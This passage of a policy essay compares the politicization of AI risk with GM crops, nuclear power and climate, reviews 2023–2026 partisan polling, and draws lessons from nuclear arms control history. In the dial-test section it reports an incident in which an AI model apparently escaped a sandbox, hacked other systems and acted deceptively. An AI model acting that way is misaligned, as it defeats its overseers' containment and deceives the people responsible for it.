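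American farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans and corn on a large scale in 1996. The first shipments reached Europe that year, just after the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, which gave Europeans a new reason to distrust official assurances about food. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2015 it allowed member states to ban farmers from growing modified crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

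These bans came from the right as well as the left. France stopped growing modified corn under the conservative president Nicolas Sarkozy, and Hungary's right-wing government wrote its opposition into the 2011 constitution.

Americans' wariness of genetically modified food has not followed party lines. Pew found in 2016 that about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats thought the food was worse for people's health. Most scientists disagreed, and a National Academies review that year found no evidence that such food was less safe. Large numbers of people can therefore reject expert opinion without dividing by party. It probably helped that neither party's leaders made the crops a political cause, and that anyone worried about them could buy something else.

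### Technologies that people held back

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three AI Impacts case studies: Heninger's on nuclear power, and two others on geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles that reflect sunlight. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

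Geoengineering might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists effectively prevented even small experiments. Challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa attributes much of this to social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined and would also lose its standing among doctors. Regulators have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. A small scientific community can also start or stop research on a subject. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, and within two years the number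 of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anybody was really tempted. Society would have gained from faster vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them. Geoengineering may not stay out of party politics. Tennessee banned it in 2024 and Florida in 2025, both under Republican governors.

Norms may be weaker for AI because many people have already built careers on it, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a data center is training a model or updating a search engine. Korzekwa also notes that the danger from reactors grows with their number, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power could therefore still fail to prevent a disaster.

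### Comparing the six cases

The table rates each case at about the time of the main decisions. For nuclear power, the "remedy" means doing without new reactors.

| Case | Cost of the remedy | Substitutes | Concentration of the industry | Visibility of harm | Expert agreement | Party leaders on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Low | Nearly ready | High | High | Partial | No |
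| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Low | Safer methods | Hardly any industry | None seen | Low | No |
| Leaded gasoline, 1985 | Low | Yes | High | Low | High | No |
| Modified crops, 1996–2016 | Low | Yes | High | None seen | High (that the food is safe) | No |
| Nuclear power, 1979 | Moderate | Yes | Fairly high | High | Fairly high (that the risk is small) | Partly |
| Fossil fuels, late 1990s | High | Few | Moderate | Low | Fairly high | Yes |
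| AI, 2026 | High | Partial | High | Low | Low | Not clearly |

Four of the factors do not distinguish the partisan cases from the rest. Experts disagreed about recombinant DNA and largely agreed about warming, the opposite of what we would expect if scientific disagreement divided parties. The ozone hole and Three Mile Island were both highly visible, but of the two issues, only nuclear power became partisan. A few companies dominated the markets for CFCs, lead additives and modified seeds, and none of these became partisan. Substitutes were scarce only for fossil fuels; nuclear power became partisan even though utilities could burn coal instead of building reactors.

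The positions of party leaders match the outcome, but they are almost part of it, so they can't explain why leaders divided in the first place. Cost also matches the outcome, but the match depends on how we rate the cost of giving up reactors. A utility in 1979 could often build a coal plant for about the same money, and if we therefore rate that cost as low, the match fails. The Kyoto vote also shows that an expensive remedy can unite the parties against it. A more modest reading is that high costs give politicians something worth fighting over, and their later choices decide whether they fight by party.

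The table also leaves out whether part of the industry gains from the remedy, a factor Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, and General Motors needed unleaded fuel. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances between such companies and environmentalists coalitions of "the green and the greedy". They expected climate policy to be harder because its costs would fall on concentrated industries while its benefits would be spread thinly.

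Six cases are very few for testing six factors. Suppose a factor has nothing to do with partisanship and singles out two of the six cases at random. There are 15 possible pairs, so the chance that it picks out nuclear power and fossil fuels is 1 in 15, or about 7 percent. With six independent factors of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (14/15)⁶ ≈ 34 percent.

Even that overstates what such a table can show, because the person filling it in already knows how the cases ended and can adjust the ratings to fit.

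Timing could instead explain the whole pattern. The decisive steps on ozone, recombinant DNA and lead all came before 1990, when the Senate still approved environmental treaties unanimously. Only the dispute over modified crops took place in the more partisan decades that followed, so it is the most useful of the four for thinking about AI, though it is only one case.

### Why AI gets the ratings it does

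Holding back superintelligence would mean giving up large profits and perhaps a military advantage. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which gives them more reason to resist restrictions. Weaker or specialized systems are only partial substitutes, because they can do many useful jobs but not everything a superintelligence could. Development is also highly concentrated, because few companies can afford to train the leading models.

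Nobody has yet seen AI cause a catastrophe on the scale that people fear from superintelligence, and researchers still disagree about whether superintelligence is coming and how dangerous it would be. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence attracted prominent figures from both sides of the party divide.

The cost of reducing AI's risks looks closer to that of replacing fossil fuels than of giving up spray cans, but it depends on the remedy. Requiring companies to test their models and report accidents would be far cheaper than banning superintelligence. If the pattern in these cases is real, such rules are less likely than a ban to divide the parties. Americans similarly gave up spray cans long before anyone asked them to replace their refrigerators.

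## Are beliefs about AI risk being politicized in the same way?

In mid-2025, Democrats and Republicans were equally worried about AI. By September 2026 Democrats were more worried on several questions, although most people in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The gap is less than half the size of the one on climate change, and it is new enough that it could still close. Nearly all the polls are about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think about superintelligence.

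### Who gains from doubt, and who gains from fear

Seth Baum suggested in 2018 that AI companies might copy the tobacco strategy. He was interested in politicized skepticism about superintelligence, for which he saw two possible motives, and took no position on whether doubts about superintelligence were justified.

One motive is profit. Strict regulation would hurt a company that expects to make money from superintelligence, so the company has a reason to tell the public that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. It could also claim that its own systems are safe and only its rivals' are dangerous.

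The other motive is to protect the reputation of AI research. Early researchers made grand predictions that failed, and after a critical report in 1973 the British research council sharply cut its funding for AI. Researchers who remember such episodes may play down superintelligence to avoid being accused of hype again. Baum expected this motive to matter less during a boom and more if the boom ended.

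In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicized skepticism. Skeptics weren't running advertising campaigns and rarely attacked the people they disagreed with. Of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. Some technology executives, including Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly doubted the danger, but Baum couldn't show that they did so to protect their businesses.

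Baum thought such a campaign, if anyone ran one, could work even better than the tobacco industry's. Outside scientists could study whether smoking caused cancer, but many of the people who understand AI best earn their living by building it. Nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists, so doubts about it would be hard to settle. Several AI companies also run social networks or search engines, which gives them a direct influence on public opinion that oil companies never had.

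Some critics make the opposite charge, that AI companies promote fear for their own benefit. Talking about danger may make a company look responsible enough for governments to leave it alone. Baum compared this to polluters advertising their concern for nature. The company may also want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or investors to hear how powerful its product is. But a claim can be self-serving and true. DuPont expected to profit from limits on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the limits were still justified.

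*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September 2026, leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. The AI leaders' position is nearly the reverse of that of the tobacco companies, which denied the danger of their products. But a company's public statements can differ from what it knows or does privately. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming correctly while its executives told the public something else, and an AI company could call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private.

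Seth Herd, who has done academic research on cognitive biases, warned in 2023 that beliefs about AI might polarize the way beliefs about climate change had. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, he predicted that frightening behavior by AI systems would make more people take the danger seriously. He cited skeptics who had become more worried after Microsoft released Bing Chat, an early chatbot that sometimes behaved aggressively. But he feared that advocates would waste such opportunities by arguing too forcefully, overstating their certainty and treating their audience as stupid. He thought the public's beliefs about AI were still weak and did not yet follow party lines, so advocates had time to get better at persuasion.

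Herd's advice is mostly about how advocates should talk to people. But voters divided on climate after their leaders did, which suggests that advocates' tone was not the main problem. Politicians' statements about AI will probably matter more than advocates' tone.

### Why the polls are hard to compare

In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party.

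The polls of September 2026 look very different. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist from September 18 to 21, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted a week later by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

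These polls asked about different things, so they don't show that the partisan gap grew from 1 point to more than 20 in 15 months. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life without calling its risks very serious. Someone else may think AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, without ever having thought about a catastrophe.

Comparing polls can mislead even when their questions are nearly the same. In July 2026, YouGov found that 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 12 points. In September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points. If each poll reached about 800 supporters of each party and was as precise as AP-NORC says its own was, chance could shift each gap by about 6 points in either direction, and the difference between the two gaps by about 9. The apparent rise of 10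 points is barely larger than that, and the two organizations also recruit their respondents in different ways.

### What the repeated questions show

Polls in which the same pollster repeats a question word for word are much better evidence of change. The Pew Research Center has repeated three questions about AI this way and published the results by party. The table combines Anderson and Bishop's figures with those in Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

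| Answer | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 points (Republicans higher) |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 point (Democrats higher) |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 1 point (Republicans higher) |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 points (Democrats higher) |
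| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 16 points (Republicans higher) |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 points (Democrats higher) |

On all three questions, Republicans became less worried and Democrats more worried. Opinion in the two parties also moved in opposite directions on climate change, but tended to rise and fall together on nuclear power.

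Figures for the whole public don't show these partisan shifts. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, that share fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, and the changes largely canceled out.

The change of president explains part of the shift. Joe Biden was in office for the earlier surveys in the table and Donald Trump for the later ones. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI depends on who runs the government, so it can change even if nobody changes their mind about AI. The change of president explains confidence in companies less well, and it can't explain why Democrats' concern about AI in daily life rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while Biden was still president, although Pew changed the wording slightly after 2021.

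The three questions measure feelings and trust, not beliefs about how likely a disaster is. Feelings and trust can differ between parties even when those beliefs do not.

One repeated survey shows a less partisan pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, but their trust fell furthest, from 41 to 35 percent.

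The surveys cover different periods, which may explain why Gallup's result seems inconsistent with Pew's finding that Republicans had become more confident in AI companies. Pew compared 2024 with February 2026, while Gallup compared 2025 with 2026. Republicans may have gained confidence when Trump returned to office and then lost some of it, but the survey questions differ too much to confirm this.

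Age could also explain some of the gap. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 47 percent to 55 percent in the year to June 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 52 percent to 47 percent. Young Americans lean Democratic, so a growing difference between young and old would widen the party gap even if party had no effect. Comparing Democrats and Republicans of the same age would show how much of the gap age does not explain.

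### Where the parties still agree

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the share was similar in both parties. Democrats and Republicans also largely agreed about protecting workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. The parties differed over these priorities long before AI became an issue.

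It is easy to support human control of AI in a poll, because respondents give up nothing by doing so. A Politico poll came closer to asking what they would give up. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead.

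This suggests that Americans disagree more about what to do than about whether a danger exists. Disagreement about policy may still lead to disagreement about the danger. People who oppose a slowdown have a reason to decide that AI isn't dangerous, just as dislike of regulation led some Republicans to reject estimates of warming.

A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found almost no party gap in perceived risk from AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans put AI in the top two of five levels of risk to society. The parties differed more on a policy question, with 54 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans supporting federal funding for AI research.

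The survey described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, so many respondents may not have been thinking about superintelligence. It also took place nearly a year before the September 2026 polls, so the parties may have agreed then and divided since.

People's use of AI does not seem to depend on their politics either. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans in a Gallup panel of workers used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for education, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries. Democrats use AI more because more of them have jobs where it is useful.

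Beliefs about jobs are a partial exception. Bloom and Makridis found no clear party difference through 2025 in how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to AI, but a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. People who saw AI as an economic threat favored policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists favored retraining. These beliefs tended to differ by party, and the researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit them. If politicians do, AI might become a partisan issue through arguments about jobs, and beliefs about catastrophe could then become partisan too.

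Environmental worries about AI are less partisan than those about several other industries. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports a 2025 poll on the environmental effects of different industries. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

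Neither party has won the public's trust on the issue. Three polls in September 2026 gave three answers:

- The New York Times and Siena found Republicans ahead by 42 percent to 40, which is within the margin of error, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage among 1,074 likely voters.
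- AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more, while 39 percent trusted neither.

Voters can easily tell which party wants to do more about climate change, but many apparently can't tell which wants to do more about AI, or don't believe that either party will handle it well.

### Signals from leaders and money for elections

Cues from political elites were the most likely immediate cause of the partisan split over climate. In the late 1990s, voters could hear leaders of the two parties taking opposite sides. On AI, the clearest cue so far has come from Trump. Rothschild describes his approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and reports that he attacked so-called doomers online in mid-September 2026. But other Republicans took more nuanced positions, and Democrats called the issue urgent without agreeing on what to do.

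The September polls that showed large partisan gaps came within two weeks of Trump's attacks, so elite cues could explain the gaps. Republicans may have followed Trump, or Democrats may have reacted against him. But insiders at AI companies also issued alarming warnings that month, which may have worried Democrats more than Republicans. Separating the two effects would require polls that asked the same people the same question before and after each event.

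Opinions of AI companies have also shifted along party lines. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known American companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta and X. Forty-four percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

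Anthropic is an exception. The partisan gap in its reputation was only 1 point, although it had angered the Trump administration in 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If voters simply adopted their leaders' view of each company, Republicans should have turned against Anthropic. Perhaps few voters had heard about the quarrel, or a company's own conduct may still count for more than its relations with the president.

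Money has entered the dispute mainly through elections. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes how opponents of AI regulation followed the cryptocurrency industry's example and set up several super PACs to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Groups that want stricter rules have also become involved in elections.

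Super PAC spending differs from the tobacco strategy because it may change the law without changing the public's beliefs. A super PAC can help a candidate who opposes regulation without mentioning AI in its advertisements. The spending is more likely to make AI partisan if most of it goes to one party, because that party's politicians would then have a reason to dismiss the danger in public. If it is spread across both parties, it could weaken regulation without dividing voters.

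Baum was writing about paid campaigns to make people doubt the danger, and there is still little evidence of them. The most vocal public skeptics are politicians who want the United States to stay ahead of China. Their skepticism may be politically motivated, but it may also be sincere.

### When an incident persuades people

In late July and mid-August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares the two rounds.

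The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Participants who heard about the incident were much more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and many were horrified.

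The result makes sense because anyone who suspects executives of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products has little reason to believe their warnings. That person can believe an incident has happened without trusting the executives.

However, the test is weak evidence. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and it changed several things between rounds. For example, it dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber from the second script and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The summary omits the number of participants and who paid for the work. Participants also gave their reactions immediately, before any politician or company could offer them a different account of the incident. Such reactions can fade, as they partly did after Three Mile Island.

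Most of the participants had never heard of the Hugging Face incident. Reporters can visit the site of a power plant accident and interview the neighbors, but an AI model that breaks out of a test environment leaves little to film. A serious AI incident may therefore fail to become a focusing event unless somebody explains it to the public.

Participants also supported specific rules whether or not they believed in a catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" to shut down AI in a crisis. Conservatives accepted such rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. If larger and more careful studies find the same thing, governments could adopt some precautions even if beliefs about superintelligence become partisan.

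### Closer to nuclear power or to fossil fuels?

AI currently has features of both histories.

| | Nuclear power | Fossil fuels | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public worry | High in both parties | High mainly among Democrats | High in both parties, higher among Democrats |
| Direction of opinion | Parties tend to move together | Parties moved apart | Pew's figures moved in opposite directions; Gallup's are less clear |
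| Local opposition | Strong, against plants | Less important to the party split | Strong, against data centers |
| Source of public doubt about the danger | Industry and government experts | Industry, think tanks, then politicians | Mainly politicians; many company leaders warn |

The resemblance to nuclear power is strongest in the opposition to data centers. According to Rothschild, both parties were struggling with how unpopular data centers had become before the midterm elections of November 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers featured prominently in major races. A data center needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity, so its neighbors have several chances to stop it, as the neighbors of a planned reactor do.

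People can object to a data center because of energy costs or the environment without thinking about superintelligence. The movement against nuclear power also began with local disputes, and national organizations grew out of them. If the same thing happens with AI, people who joined because of their electricity bills could end up in a movement with much broader aims.

Superintelligence also has several qualities that made people dread nuclear power. It is new, most people would have no choice about being exposed to it, and it could kill very many people at once. Today's AI is more familiar. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults were using chatbots in February 2026. Familiarity helped make coal less frightening than reactors, but it has not had that effect on young people's views of AI. Adults under 30 are more likely than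 older adults to use AI and also more likely to expect it to harm society.

AI resembles fossil fuels in how party opinion has recently moved. In Pew's surveys, the partisan gap in confidence in AI companies changed direction and widened by about as much in two years as the climate gap did between 1998 and 2001. The climate gap then grew for decades. But the gap on nuclear power has often been above 20 points without growing in the same way, so the size of the AI gap is little help in predicting how it will change.

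AI still looks closer to nuclear power, because worry is common in both parties and neither party has a settled position. This could change, given the movement since 2023, and would probably change faster if Democratic leaders united behind a slowdown while Republican leaders united against one.

Better polling could show whether beliefs about AI risk are becoming politicized. The most useful question would be about a fact, such as how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills millions of people in the next 20 years. Pollsters would need to ask the same people several times a year, to distinguish people changing their minds from people changing parties. If a serious incident raised both Democrats' and Republicans' estimates, AI would be following the nuclear pattern. If only Democrats' estimates rose, or Republicans' fell, it would be following the climate pattern.

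Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats under Biden, and Democrats have become the more worried party under Trump. If the gap reverses again under the next Democratic president, then Americans' worry about AI depends partly on who is in charge of it. Climate change and nuclear power would not be good guides to that pattern, because the parties have kept the same sides on both issues through several changes of president.

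Researchers could also compare what AI companies' own staff conclude about the danger with what the companies and the groups they fund tell the public. This kind of comparison exposed Exxon, but only decades after its forecasts. Laws that require AI companies to publish their risk assessments would let researchers make the comparison much sooner.

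## What does the history of nuclear weapons say about controlling superintelligence?

People asking how governments could control superintelligence turn mainly to the history of nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that this analogy appears to have won out over at least fifty others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. People who want restraint use the same history. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Sam Altman suggested an AI counterpart to the commission that regulates American nuclear plants (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

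Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, prefer the nuclear comparison because comparisons to electricity and the printing press don't convey the danger to national security. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, prefer it because the 1940s offer a rare case in which the great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the one country that had it considered giving it up.

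### Szilard's secret

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized that neutrons might set off a chain reaction, in which each reaction causes more than one other. He saw that such a reaction could power a bomb, so he told few people. He patented the idea in 1934 and transferred the patent to the British Navy to keep it secret.

The physicist Leo Szilard could easily keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret while almost nobody else had thought of it. In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and published the result. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to keep quiet. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April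 1939 it published evidence that fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a nuclear project.

Katja Grace studied whether Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research out of print reduced the danger. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of her findings, the French paper he failed to stop led several powers to start weapons programs. He did keep other results unpublished, including Fermi's work on graphite, a material for reactors, and Grace thinks he probably slowed the German project. But that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons, so the delay may not have mattered much.

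Voluntary secrecy is fragile because everyone has to take part. Suppose ten research groups know a dangerous idea and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Many more than ten groups work on AI, and researchers have published much of the basic science. AI companies now keep more of their methods to themselves, but a company that hides a dangerous method from its rivals can still use it.

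In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt, who set up a committee that achieved little. In 1941 British scientists sent the committee a report showing that a bomb was feasible, but the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. The United States committed to building a bomb only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British program, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. So even a correct warning that reaches the president may have little effect for years.

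### What leaked from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb, had military security and a main laboratory hidden in the desert. Soviet spies still obtained about 10,000 typed pages from the American and British programs, by one Soviet estimate. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at the laboratory, passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet program by one to two years.

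Physicists who passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union rarely did it for money. Soviet recruiters found that physicists responded better to appeals to the good of the world, and the Soviet Union was an American ally at the time.

Secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. In August 1945 the US government published an account of the project, partly to establish what scientists could safely discuss. The first edition mentioned a problem that had unexpectedly disrupted the reactors. The second edition omitted that sentence, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned that the problem was important. Ord thinks the Soviets learned little else from the account that they didn't already know, while Zaidi and Dafoe call the account especially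 helpful to them.

Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the work of making AI more powerful. Some people have suggested leaving safety until just before AI reaches general intelligence, but that would require a lead over rivals long enough to do the safety work. Ord estimates that even with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

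Ord guesses that spying will remain effective, though he grants some force to the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this well, helped by a network of committed communists that no country has today. He suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did.

Theft may be a bigger problem for AI than it was for the bomb. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb by October 1945 but did not test one until August 1949, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors. A rival that already owned enough chips could use a stolen AI method much sooner. If it stole the weights of a finished model, it could run the model almost at once.

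### The rise and failure of the Baruch Plan

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill, and then Roosevelt, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk.

Less than two years later, the US government was considering a more radical plan than Bohr's. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientific adviser, assumed that inspections alone could not prevent cheating. It proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the UN, and Baruch rewrote the plan. His opening speech on June 14, 1946, offered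 a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a rival plan.

| | Acheson and Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | UN authority | Mostly private industry | No international owner |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages | Given up late in the process | Destroyed within three months |
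| First move | Setting up the UN authority | Survey of Soviet resources | American disarmament |
| Cheating | Facilities spread among countries, so none gains too much if the plan collapses | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own violators; veto stays |

In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everybody understood as a veto. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

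One obstacle was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, since the Americans knew little about its atomic research or its uranium supplies. Under Baruch's plan, it would have to disclose both at the start, while the United States could still back out and keep its bombs. Gromyko's plan had the reverse problem, because the United States would have to destroy its bombs before the two sides had agreed on inspections.

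Inspection was another obstacle to international control, because any scheme open enough to assure the Americans that Stalin had no secret program would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off, and better treaty drafting cannot remove it.

Neither government wanted a deal enough to accept such risks. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Stalin had already committed to building his own bomb. By mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviets also hoped to learn about the American program. Secrecy also confused the Americans' own planning. In one war plan from January 1946, planners assumed that the country had 196 atomic bombs when it had about seven.

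American support for international control also divided by party. At the same time, Congress was arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should run the domestic nuclear energy program. Republicans tended to side with the military, which also opposed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that the split would have been milder if the two debates had not overlapped.

They conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that only very different circumstances could have, such as two superpowers of roughly equal strength. They also warn that this is a single case, and that the American records are much better than the Soviet ones.

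Some circumstances are better for a deal on AI than they were for one on nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on AI, so a deal need not begin with one side giving up something the other has never had. Zaidi and Dafoe also think today's great powers know more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did. But no AI disaster has shown everyone the danger, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

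Once a country can survive an attack and strike back, additional nuclear weapons bring it little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, which may be the most important difference between the two technologies. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If whoever leads in AI keeps gaining from the lead, that mutual vulnerability may never develop.

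### An inspection agency for AI

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much more modest than the body Acheson and Lilienthal wanted; for example, it owns no mines. States declare their nuclear material, inspectors measure it, and a shortfall may mean that somebody is making a bomb.

Nuclear inspections work because nuclear material is physical and can't be copied. AI software can be copied and isn't physical, but the chips that run it are. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that if inspectors focus on chips, verifying what countries do with AI could become no harder than verifying nuclear weapons has been. Inspectors would still need a way to tell what the chips were doing.

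In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, starting with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed, and instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and went on testing underground.

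That compromise might not work for superintelligence, because a satellite can spot a data center but a training run produces no blast or fallout to detect. Hickey, also in Hatz's review, draws a more practical lesson from a later missile treaty, which is to make permitted and forbidden systems easy to tell apart before verifying compliance.

### Chips as uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control high-end chips as they control uranium, which depends on the chips being scarce. Governments would keep track of where every such chip is by tracking shipments and having chips report their location. The main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

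The history of uranium suggests that controlling a key material can slow a rival but not stop it. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and what its troops found in Germany let it start its first plutonium reactor about a year earlier than it otherwise could have. But low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control in the long run, and the Soviet Union still built a bomb. A spy had also told Moscow about the Western effort to buy up ore, which gave it evidence that its allies were working against it.

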